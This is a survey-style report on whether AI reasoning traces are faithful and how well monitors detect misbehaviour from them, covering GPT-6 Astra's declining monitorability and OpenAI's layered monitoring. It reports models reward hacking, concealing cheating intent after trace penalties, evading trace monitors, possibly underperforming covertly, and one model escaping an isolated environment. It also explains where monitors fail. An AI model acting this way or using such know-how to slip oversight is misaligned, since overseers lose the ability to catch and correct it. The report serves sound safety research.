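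Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same problem in work posted in May 2026, which also checked the tests against traces built to have a known answer. Angdembay and colleagues report that scores based on altering the trace again fell below chance. Evidence from altered prompts, human labels and purpose-built traces therefore counts against using an answer's sensitivity to edits as a measure of faithfulness. An edit can still show that a particular step mattered, as it did in the television problem, but the size of its effect is not a valid score for the whole trace.

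The second row of the table shows how benchmark scores can mislead. About 69% of the unfaithful traces had wrong answers, so a method could score well just by detecting mistakes. Among traces with wrong answers, none of the scores calculated by formula was detectably better than chance. GPT-4o mini scored 0.83 on traces with correct answers and 0.68 on those with wrong ones.

GPT-4o mini's lead may partly reflect how people made the labels. Two of the four models are closed, so the annotators had to judge their traces without access to the models' internals. A model that reads the same text may agree with the annotators because it flags the same suspicious passages, and both would miss a trace that is unfaithful but reads well. Traces made unfaithful on purpose have a different weakness. Angdembay and colleagues told seven models to answer first and write the reasoning afterwards, then trained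 probes to recognise the resulting traces. These probes did not identify the unfaithful traces in the benchmark. Probes trained on traces with hints did so in some settings, which suggests that staged rationalisation is a poor substitute for genuine rationalisation.

In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in autumn 2025, Anthropic wrote that it lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) quotes this passage and argues that the usual tests become less useful as models improve. These tests plant a hint in the prompt and, if the model switches its answer to match, check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Once a model stops following the hints, there are no switched answers to check.

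### Whether a trace is an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace alone does not explain an answer. By their definition, a faithful explanation is a simplified but correct account of what caused the output. It can leave out most of the computation, but it has to meet four conditions:

- **Causal relevance:** changing a step would affect the conclusion.
- **Causal dependence:** the conclusion comes from the stated reasoning and not from something else.
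- **Completeness:** the account includes every critical cause.
- **Soundness:** the steps follow the rules of good reasoning.

If the note tilted the comparison of the four drugs, the doctor's trace could meet the first condition and would still fail the third.

Soundness fits poorly with the other three conditions. If a model relied on a false total of 320 mg, a faithful trace would have to include that mistake. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but they also call the four conditions jointly necessary. Their argument doesn't depend on soundness, since the evidence from hints and lookup tables concerns the other three.

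They also show that the issue matters in practice. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and in 21.7% the method or safety argument depended on traces reflecting the model's real computation. The same was true of 14 of 35 papers on medical AI. The researchers don't object to people using traces, but they want anyone who presents one as an explanation to test it and report the result.

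Mayne and colleagues start from what an explanation is useful for. If it reveals how a model makes decisions, someone who reads it should be better at predicting what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models descriptions of people, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and asked for a decision and an explanation. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide if one or two details changed, with and without seeing the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

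gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions improve from 70% to 80% correct, the gain is 10 of the 30 points available, or 33%. Across the 18 models, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Most of the explanations were written for users, but the researchers reached the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces.

Part of this gain does not depend on a model's knowledge of itself. When the researchers substituted an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain fell only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. Any capable model's explanation of why someone might give that answer could therefore provide roughly nine-tenths of the gain. The remainder was small but consistent across all five families, and it is better evidence than the total gain that models can report something about their own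 decisions.

Explanations could also badly mislead predictors. In one dilemma, a car could carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Roughly 5% to 15% of explanations misled every predictor, depending on the model.

The doctor's trace can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the model remembered that C was the right drug and then wrote a sound comparison. The trace would fail Barez and colleagues' test because the answer did not depend on it. It might pass Mayne and colleagues' test, since a reader could use the pharmacology to predict correctly what the model would recommend for a patient with healthy kidneys. But if the model was following the note, changing the colleague's preference to B would change the answer to B, and the trace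 would fail both tests.

Prediction is the more useful standard for a hospital deciding how far to rely on the system over thousands of patients. It is not enough for an investigator asking why the system recommended C to one patient who then died, because a trace that predicts the system's usual behaviour may still be wrong about what caused that recommendation.

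## Why an incomplete trace can still be evidence

A reasoning trace can reveal misbehaviour even when it misstates where an answer came from. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, illustrates this with an invented case. A model gets a mathematics problem that it cannot solve, along with a clue that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. After failing to solve the problem, the model writes that in a dream it was supposed to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 to the 16 and answers 23. The dream is made up, so the trace misstates the answer's source, but a reader can still see that the model did not get 23 by solving the problem.

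A trace that leaves out what made the difference to an answer fails as an explanation of it, but the trace can still be evidence of a behaviour if it is more likely to appear when the behaviour is present than when it is absent. Guan and colleagues therefore argue in *Monitoring Monitorability* that most practical uses of a trace don't require proof that it is faithful. A monitor always has access to only part of what went on, such as a few actions or some of the activations, and what matters is how well it can identify the behaviour from that part.

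### What a flag and a clean trace are worth

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1 run in 1,000. Incriminating text appears in the traces of 60% of those runs and 1% of harmless ones, perhaps because the model sometimes considers cheating and decides against it. This is what a monitor that flags all such text would find in 100,000 runs:

| | Flagged | Clean trace | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving runs | 60 | 40 | 100 |
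| Harmless runs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Probability of misbehaviour | 60 ÷ 1,059 = 5.7% | 40 ÷ 98,941 = 0.04% | 0.1% |

A flagged run is 57 times as likely to involve misbehaviour as a run whose trace nobody has read, while a run with a clean trace is only about two and a half times less likely to. Most flags are still false alarms, but a team could find 60 of the 100 bad runs by reviewing only the flagged ones, about 1% of the total. Korbak and colleagues note that false alarms matter less when the system can easily discard a suspicious action and have the model try again.

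The general rule uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

odds after reading = odds before × (how often misbehaving runs look like this ÷ how often harmless runs do)

The ratio in brackets is 60 ÷ 1, or 60, for a flag and 40 ÷ 99, or about 0.4, for a clean trace. If incriminating text appeared in only 0.1% of harmless runs, a flag would raise the probability of misbehaviour to 38%, but a clean trace would lower it by almost the same amount as before. Clean traces would be more reassuring if incriminating text appeared in more than 60% of misbehaving runs.

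An outright admission in a trace is strong evidence of misbehavior because harmless runs rarely contain one. Korbak and colleagues give examples from misbehaving models, including "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". A clean trace is weaker evidence that a run was harmless, because a misbehaving model can also produce one if it does the incriminating part of its reasoning in its activations.

The 60% also depends on the model. According to the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's traces contain less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. If the figure in the example fell from 60% to 30%, a flag would still raise the probability to 2.9%, but a clean trace would lower it only to 0.07%. Researchers can measure the figure only on misbehaviour they already know about, much of it staged. It could be much lower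 for a model that deliberately hid its reasoning.

### Persuasive traces

The same rule applies to a user deciding whether to believe an answer. Suppose the doctor's system is right 70% of the time, and it gives a persuasive trace with 80% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. After reading a persuasive trace, the doctor should still think there is a 70% chance the answer is right. If only 40% of the wrong answers came with persuasive traces, the chance would rise to 82%. The doctor sees one trace at a time and can't tell which case applies.

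The trace about the four drugs also doesn't help the doctor judge whether the colleague's note swayed the model, because a capable model could write the same sound pharmacology either way. If the doctor put the chance at 20% before reading the trace, there is no reason to change that estimate afterward.

### Why hard tasks may force reasoning into the text

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a misbehaving model might write something incriminating. The first is propensity, since models tend to think out loud even when they don't have to. This could change if a model learned that someone was monitoring its trace. The second reason, necessity, is more promising because a model that cannot carry out a plan without writing parts of it down will reveal those parts whatever its habits are.

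A transformer can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps without writing. The argument from necessity assumes that the most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying its own weights out of the developer's systems, take more steps than that, and that people can understand what the model writes.

In another 2025 paper, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues developed the argument by distinguishing reasoning that serves as computation from reasoning that serves as rationalisation. A model that has already settled on its answer can leave anything out of the text that follows, but a model still working out its answer has to write down whatever it needs for the next step. They argue that earlier experiments in which models concealed the influence of a hint all involved rationalisation, because the hints, such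 as a professor favouring option C, took no work to understand.

METR tested this idea with 131 clues of varying difficulty, attached to mathematics problems that the model had failed ten times out of ten. Some clues stated the answer, while others required several steps, such as solving a riddle in an email and adding 4. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model could not have understood the clue without writing out its reasoning. Only three traces plausibly omitted both the steps and any mention of a clue. Dhoot's *LLM CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires …* reports a similar pattern in 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without saying so, but seldom did this with hints that required computation.

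METR also gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and had it classify whether the model had used one. It flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It was almost as accurate on clues simple enough to use without written reasoning. If misbehaviour occurred in 1 run in 1,000 and were as easy to detect, a cleared trace would be very reassuring, lowering the probability of misbehaviour from 0.1% to about 0.0007%. A flag would raise it only to 2.5%.

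But real misbehaviour may be much harder to detect. The models could not solve the problems without the clues, so they probably had no convincing solution to write down, and a correct answer with no working looks suspicious. By contrast, the doctor's model can write a sound comparison of the drugs whether or not it follows the note. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and acknowledges that this may have made them mention the clues more often.

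*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates a limit on how much a model can do without writing. It counts the longest chain of basic operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the chain is at most 4,490 operations in the smallest version and 11,662 in the largest. If a model passed its internal state from token to token without turning it into text, the chain would grow with the length of the text. These limits come from the architecture and don't show which tasks a trained model can do without writing out its reasoning.

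The premises are open to doubt. Korbak and colleagues concede that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, especially once people trust AI systems with high-stakes work. An agent with access to a hospital's prescribing system could do serious harm in one step.

Models are also getting better at reasoning without writing it down. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) link this ability to better text prediction in the first stage of training and to some changes in architecture. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces. The forum post *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports that, without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra can handle tasks about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model can. The reason is disputed. Fortune's *Reports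 OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a design that keeps part of the reasoning out of natural language. But *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

### Influences that a necessary trace leaves out

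Even when a model needs its trace to reach the answer, the trace can leave out something that affected it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* shows this with difficult classification tasks, including the diagnosis of thyroid disease from patient records. The researchers deleted one detail from a record, such as the patient's sex, and compared how often the model gave the correct diagnosis with and without it. Suppose it is correct in 50% of runs with the detail and 40% without:

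minimum share of correct answers that the detail influenced = (50 − 40) ÷ 50 = 20%

If fewer than 20% of the correct runs have traces that use the detail in their reasoning, the traces leave out some of the detail's influence. To rule out rationalisation, the researchers separately examined cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a trace.

In those cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct thyroid diagnoses, and another item in the record influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either as a reason in its traces. Most of their influence must still have come through the reasoning itself, because when the researchers took reasoning written without a detail and added the detail just before the answer, it had only 7% to 14% of its usual effect.

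*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes a mechanism that could produce this result. A model makes many small choices as it writes, and a piece of information can influence several of them without appearing in the text, while each step still looks plausible. This may be enough to bias a diagnosis, but the post argues that it would not let a model carry out a complex scheme.

The thyroid experiment is therefore compatible with METR's. A model has to decode a difficult clue step by step, whereas it can take account of a patient's sex a little at a time while thinking about something else. The thyroid study suggests, but does not test, that monitoring will become reliable when the behaviour itself requires enough consecutive steps. By that reasoning, a monitor has a fair chance of detecting a detailed plan to falsify a prescription but could easily miss the effect of the colleague's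 note.

The study is limited evidence about dangerous behaviour because it covers only harmless influences on models with up to 31 billion parameters. A model could also get a perfect score by calling every detail in the record influential, and such a trace would not help a monitor tell which details mattered.

### Missing information and mistakes by the monitor

When a monitor misses something, either the trace didn't contain the necessary information or the monitor failed to use it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, separate these possibilities mathematically. Their monitor reads the prompt and trace, then predicts whether the output has some property, for example whether a program cheats on its tests. They define uplift as the gain over a monitor that reads only the prompt, so uplift doesn't measure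 the gain over a monitor that reads the model's actions.

They start with an ideal monitor, which knows exactly how likely the model is to produce each output after any given trace. For this monitor:

0 ≤ uplift ≤ √(2 × I)

Here I is the mutual information between the trace and the property, given the prompt. It measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the property on average. When I is zero, no monitor can gain anything from the trace.

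A trace can reveal a lot about a model's output without revealing whether it has the property a monitor is checking for. Suppose a model might write any of 16 equally likely programs, 8 of which cheat. Its trace narrows the possibilities to 4, of which 2 cheat, so the chance of cheating is still 50%. The necessity argument falls short of a guarantee for the same reason. If a model needs its trace to solve a task, the trace must carry information about the output, but not necessarily the information the monitor needs.

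Real monitors also make mistakes that an ideal monitor would not. Anwar and colleagues divide these into an information gap, where the monitor misjudges what output will follow from the trace, and elicitation error, where it would misjudge the property it is checking for even if it knew the output.

| Problem | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Information missing from the trace | The trace discusses variable names, and nothing in it bears on whether the program cheats | Another source of evidence, or a model trained to put more in its trace |
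| Information gap | The trace describes the cheat in code words that the monitor does not understand | A monitor that predicts this model better, such as a copy of it |
| Elicitation error | The monitor foresees a program that returns stored answers but does not recognise this as cheating | A more capable monitor, more computation or clearer instructions |

They expect elicitation error to be the larger of the two for current models, which are not good at hiding messages in their reasoning. The jury that passed bad security analyses is consistent with this, because it failed despite having the reference answer.

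A longer record can make a real monitor less accurate, although an ideal one would ignore any text that didn't help. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a UK AI Security Institute test in which GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it read only the actions and 51% when it also read the full trace.

### A monitor that did not need the trace

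A monitor can also succeed without getting anything from the trace. Li and colleagues added a note to 398 exam questions saying that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong option, and DeepSeek-14B chose that option on 112 of them. They then tested GPT-5.4 as a monitor on 22 cases. In 11, DeepSeek had switched from the correct answer to the professor's, and in the other 11 it had kept the correct answer. GPT-5.4 saw the question, the trace, DeepSeek's answer and the correct answer. It classified all 22 cases correctly, which it could have done by comparing the two answers.

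A rule based only on the final answer would have done equally well, because the swayed answers in the set were all wrong and the rest were all right. The experiment therefore shows that the monitor could detect the behaviour, but not that the trace helped it do so.

Li and colleagues also checked whether traces mentioned the professor's opinion as a consideration. Of 30 traces they could label clearly, 22 (73%) did. The model had switched its answer in only 9 of the 30 cases, so at least 13 of the other 21 traces also mentioned the professor's opinion. A mention was therefore at most 1.6 times as likely when the note had changed the answer as when it had not. Tests of faithfulness give a model credit for such mentions, but here a mention was weak evidence that the note had changed the answer.

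The researchers propose that anyone making a claim about oversight should state which links they have tested between the model, the trace, the answer and the monitor. They apply this standard to a university that is checking whether an AI tutor defers to false claims of authority. Their evidence would justify using the monitor to flag answers swayed by such claims in similar cases, but not presenting the trace to students as an account of how the tutor reached its answer.

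To find out whether the trace adds anything, researchers would need cases that a monitor cannot sort by the answer alone. They could include notes that favour the correct option, where some notes change the model's answer and others match the answer it would have given anyway. The doctor's question may be such a case, because the model might have recommended C without the note.

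## How well monitors detect misbehaviour from traces

In most published tests, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning trace catches more misbehaviour than one that sees only the model's actions. The advantage narrowed in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose traces are often short and sometimes empty.

### From the record to the flag

A monitoring system reads a record of what a model did, looks for a specified behaviour, and raises a flag when the evidence passes a threshold. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that a second language model could read such records and flag cheating on coding tasks. One argument for using a model was that a person can't realistically check 10,000 lines of code written by a better programmer.

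OpenAI's current monitoring system has up to four layers, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. Classifiers first scan the model's activations and flag possible concerns, even if this causes false alarms. To find what they miss, OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of the activity they clear. Its most advanced training runs and its own coding traffic skip this scan and start at the next layer. There, a language model reads the agent's recent conversation, trace and tool use for signs of deception, unauthorised actions or attempts to manipulate an evaluation. If it finds any, an investigating agent reconstructs the events and can run code to examine the evidence. For sensitive work inside the company, a final layer compares the conversation with outside evidence, such as network logs, before deciding whether to alert a person.

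High-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's staff within 15 minutes, and some automatically pause the work. In September 2026, a model in training found a way onto the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

Flagged cases from outside customers do not routinely go to OpenAI's reviewers. The system can pause the conversation and give the user information to review, and a business can have alerts sent to its own security team. If an agent at the doctor's hospital triggered a flag, the hospital might be the only one to look into it.

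A monitor also can't detect misbehaviour in runs it never reads. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that monitors now cover most internal and external uses of its leading models. But when METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, inspected OpenAI's internal monitoring system in July and August, they found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

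### Scoring a monitor

Suppose a monitor rates each run from 0 to 100 for suspicion, and the team using it chooses the rating at which it raises a flag. If 1 run in 1,000 involves misbehaviour, three possible thresholds might work out like this:

| Runs flagged | Misbehaving runs flagged | Harmless runs cleared | g-mean² | Flags in 100,000 runs | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0% | 0 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
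| Rated 50 or more | 80% | 90% | 0.72 | 10,070 | 0.8% |
| Rated 80 or more | 60% | 99% | 0.59 | 1,059 | 5.7% |

The share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags is its true positive rate, and the share of harmless runs that it clears is its true negative rate. The score that OpenAI uses, g-mean², is the square of the geometric mean of the two rates. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the formula as a simple product:

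g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

At a threshold of 50, the score is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or clears everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores at most 0.25 on average.

The score does not reflect how rare misbehaviour is. In the table, a threshold of 50 scores higher than a threshold of 80, but it produces nearly ten times as many flags, and more than 99% of them are false alarms. A team with few reviewers might sensibly choose the lower-scoring threshold. Alternatively, it could follow a permissive first check with stricter ones, as OpenAI does.

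### Three kinds of test

The most widely used tests come from Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, whose suite has 13 evaluations covering 24 environments (summarised in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, 2025). In each, one model performs a task, a monitor answers a question about what the model did, and the researchers compare the monitor's answer with a known label.

In intervention tests, researchers change something in the model's input and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. The colleague's note would be one such change. Process tests use tasks with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that can be solved only with certain theorems. Experts list these solutions in advance, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In outcome-property tests, the monitor has to predict something about the output that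 researchers can measure reliably, such as whether a program cheats.

The suite covers ordinary reasoning as well as bias, lying, cheating and sycophancy (trying too hard to please or agree with the user). Including ordinary reasoning helps because a well-behaved model may give researchers no misbehaviour to detect. When *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) ran the published part of the suite on a Google model, the model never misbehaved on the one outcome-property test available, so there was nothing to score.

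Intervention tests are the hardest to score. Suppose the doctor's model answers C in 60 of 100 runs with the note and 40 of 100 without it. The note accounts for at least 20 of the 60, but nobody can tell which ones, so researchers have to compare many runs with and without it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) explains that because false alarms are possible in both sets of runs, the score for these tests combines the true positive rate with the geometric mean of two true negative rates, one for each set.

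Chance can also make a note look influential. If researchers picked the questions where C became more common and then scored the monitor on those same runs, they would overestimate the note's effect. Guan and colleagues' method uses one batch of runs to choose the questions and another to score the monitor. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which another developer applies the method to its own model, adds that a question is dropped if the effect disappears in the second batch.

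The researchers give the monitor one of three sets of material. A trace-only monitor sees the prompt and the trace. An action-only monitor sees the prompt, the answer, and any tool calls and their results. A full-context monitor sees all of this. Uplift is the full-context score minus the action-only score, and it measures how much the trace adds. Comparing the trace-only and action-only scores shows only which source is more informative alone.

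### The first results

In December 2025 OpenAI reported that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor. It also found that, in almost every setting, monitors that read the trace were substantially more effective than those that read only the actions and answers. The clearest exception was a sycophancy test called Scruples, where monitors did very poorly.

Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A longer trace gives the model more chances to write down the step a monitor needs, but length isn't the only thing that matters. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* found DiffusionGemma about as monitorable as the corresponding Gemma model, even though DiffusionGemma wrote shorter traces on every test.

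OpenAI studied the effect of model size by training a family of models, the largest of which used more than 100 times as much computation in initial training as the smallest. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it may need to write less. Among models of similar ability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was often more monitorable than a larger one that reasoned briefly. The smaller model needed more computation to answer and might be slightly less capable, a drawback that OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". However, OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well.

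In the two large reinforcement learning runs that OpenAI examined, monitorability rose early in training and then changed little. The company cautioned that much larger runs might reduce it.

More capable monitors were generally better at detecting misbehaviour, as were monitors that reasoned for longer. In one comparison, longer reasoning helped more when the monitor could read the trace than when it saw only the actions.

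OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had meaningfully used a hint. This made monitoring more accurate, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly the first time. The gain was smaller if the monitor read the model's reply but not the new trace. A doctor who asked the same question would normally see only the reply, or perhaps a summary of the trace.

### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

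OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applied the suite to the new model and to GPT-5.6 Sol, with GPT-5.6 Sol also acting as the monitor. Averaged over the tests, the results were:

| What the monitor could read | GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Trace only | Lower at most trace lengths, with a smaller gap on longer traces |
| Actions only | Higher |
| Both | Lower at most output lengths |

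The benefit of reading the trace shrank because monitors performed worse with the full record and better with the actions alone. Reading the trace still helped substantially on average, but it can also worsen a monitor's performance, as it did in the UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra as a monitor.

Trace-only scores declined mostly because Astra wrote shorter traces that omitted or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. It also produced empty or nearly empty traces more often. When OpenAI compared long traces of similar length, the gap largely closed on three of the tests where Astra had fallen behind: a sabotage test called SHADE-Arena, a set of coding tasks that could not be completed honestly, and a set of health questions with missing evidence.

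The size of the decline depends on whether OpenAI compares the models at the same reasoning setting or at the same trace length. At the medium setting, Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on almost every test, and the gap was especially large because Astra wrote much less. Comparing traces of equal length helps explain the decline, but comparing equal settings is closer to what customers would experience, because they choose a setting and not the length of each trace.

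Astra can also do more without writing. The UK AI Security Institute found that, with no reasoning trace, it could solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra also wrote much less after OpenAI mentioned that a monitor would read its trace. (The next section considers how training and architecture may have contributed.)

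Wording made a smaller difference. On the impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as a normal way of organising code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly wrote that it was bypassing a constraint. Astra's wording is easier for a monitor to miss, though OpenAI does not treat it as proof of deliberate concealment. The Institute also found that Astra's traces were more compressed than those of earlier models and contained more unclear phrases.

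Some of Astra's gains in the action-only tests were real. On two tests, its final answers more often acknowledged that the intervention had influenced them. OpenAI discounts other gains. On the sabotage test, Astra scored better because it hid a violation less skilfully than GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of whether models ask for permission, much of the difference came from two runs that the monitor had misjudged.

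Small samples are a wider problem for these comparisons. OpenAI leaves out an outcome-property result if it has fewer than three examples of the behaviour, so a published result could be based on only three. Catching one more of those three would raise the true positive rate by 33 percentage points.

### When the trace gives an independent-looking reason

On two tests, Astra remained harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol even when both wrote long traces. One test concerned destructive actions, and the other, Health Queries: Patient Opinion, closely resembles the doctor's case. In the health test, the intervention shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its traces appeared unrelated to the intervention.

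This misleads users and monitors in the same way. Both see a possibly sound medical argument for the answer and have no obvious reason to look for another cause. Researchers can detect the influence only by comparing many runs.

Action-only monitors made one of their real gains on the same test. Astra's final answers mentioned the intervention more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so a user might learn from the answer about an influence that the trace omits. A monitor that reads only the trace would miss it. *Lie to Me* had found the opposite tendency in other models.

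### When a monitor needs the trace

OpenAI expects the actions alone to reveal many severe kinds of misbehaviour. If an agent deletes a hospital's records without permission, a monitor doesn't need the trace to detect that something is wrong.

Deliberate underperformance is much harder to detect this way. A model that does badly on a safety test might be unable to do the task or might be hiding what it can do, and its answers could be identical in both cases. The trace could distinguish the two cases only if the model wrote down its intention. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

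OpenAI's card and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* report that GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon could often get past monitors that read only the trace, in tests that told the models to evade monitoring or gave them a reason to. But monitors that were designed for the tests and given the full context caught nearly all of Astra's sabotage.

The decline did not reverse with GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. As Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model's system card reports that it is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests. Monitors given both its trace and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes it harder to know whether test results will hold in ordinary use.

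Commercial pressure may make traces even shorter, since customers pay less when a model uses fewer output tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results with fewer output tokens, including 22% fewer for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work. If much of that reduction comes from the trace, monitors will have less reasoning to examine.

### Google's and Anthropic's results

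Google and Anthropic have also reported that their newest models are becoming harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman compared what the three companies had disclosed by mid-October 2026.

| Developer | Tests of detection | Comparison used to measure the trace's value | Assessment of recent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Guan and colleagues' suite, and separate tests of evasion | Trace only, actions only and both | A "substantial decrease" in trace monitorability for GPT-6 Astra |
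| Google DeepMind | LinuxArena, a version of an internal codebase, and honeypots | Trace only, actions only and both | Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging" to monitor than past models |
| Anthropic | Several adversarial datasets, SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena | With and without the trace, on SHADE-Arena | Concerns about monitorability, particularly for its Mythos models |

SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena test whether agents can carry out harmful side tasks without a monitor detecting them. A honeypot is a planted opportunity to misbehave.

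Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more reassuring about the traces themselves. It concludes that they remain "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation" (quoted in Davies and Bearman). This describes how the model writes by default, so it doesn't rule out concealment when the model has a reason to hide something.

Anthropic's evidence is mixed too. Its automated audits continue to find unfaithful reasoning, but the scores are improving in its more powerful models.

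All three companies also measure controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about how its trace should look, such as writing only in lowercase. A model with more control could more easily keep incriminating text out of its trace, though it may not do so. Anthropic found slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos Preview with the most effective prompt. Google found that Argon had no more control than Gemini 3.1 Pro when their traces were equally long. But *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than any current model, so Google's comparison is not very reassuring.

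### Why the figures cannot be compared

Two tests of the same models can give very different figures. In OpenAI's controllability test, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute reported 93% for Astra and 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate was much higher in both tests, but comparing OpenAI's figure for Astra with the Institute's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol would make the increase look small.

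Formulas differ as well. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score from another benchmark, MonitorBench. For the doctor's question, it would be:

score = share of C answers flagged ÷ minimum share of C answers due to the note

The score is capped at 1. If the monitor flags 15 of the 60 C answers given with the note, and the note accounts for at least 20 of those 60, the score is 25% ÷ 33%, or 0.75. A monitor that flags all 60 scores 1, because the formula doesn't penalise false alarms. G-mean² gives a score of 0 to a monitor that flags every run.

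How monitorable traces appear also depends on the developer's choice of monitor, the tasks, the amount of reasoning the model is allowed, and the labels. A stronger monitor can make the same traces look more monitorable. When OpenAI reviewed Astra's results on the permission test, it found that most of the apparent misses were disagreements between the monitor and the grader, for example about which file operation needed approval.

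Researchers could remove many of these differences by running the same tests with the same monitor on every model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* does this for two models, Beam and GLM-5.3-Flash, and finds that they perform equally well on the process tests and on one test of cheating. Beam's developer chose GLM-5.3-Flash partly because it exposes its full trace. Outsiders can't run the same comparison on the leading OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models without special access to their raw traces. Even reasoning summaries may be missing, as up to 80% of Astra's were on long cybersecurity tasks when the UK AI Security Institute tested it through the ordinary API.

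## How training and model design change the trace

OpenAI is still investigating why GPT-6 Astra's traces give monitors less useful information than those of earlier models. Training can have this effect when a reward depends on the trace, even indirectly. The model learns to write whatever earns the reward, and a trace that reveals less of its actual reasoning may earn more. Model design can also have this effect, because some models can do more of their reasoning before they write anything.

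### Penalising suspicious thoughts

In March 2025, OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, in which Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained a reasoning model on programming tasks and rewarded it when its code passed a set of tests. The model found ways to pass without solving the task, such as making the program stop before the tests ran, and it often wrote in its trace that it meant to do so. A second model could catch much of this cheating by reading the traces. The researchers then added this monitor to the training, so that an attempt earned a smaller reward if its trace looked suspicious.

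Models less often stated an intent to cheat, but some of the cheating continued. According to the summary in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the penalty led models to hide their intent while still cheating.

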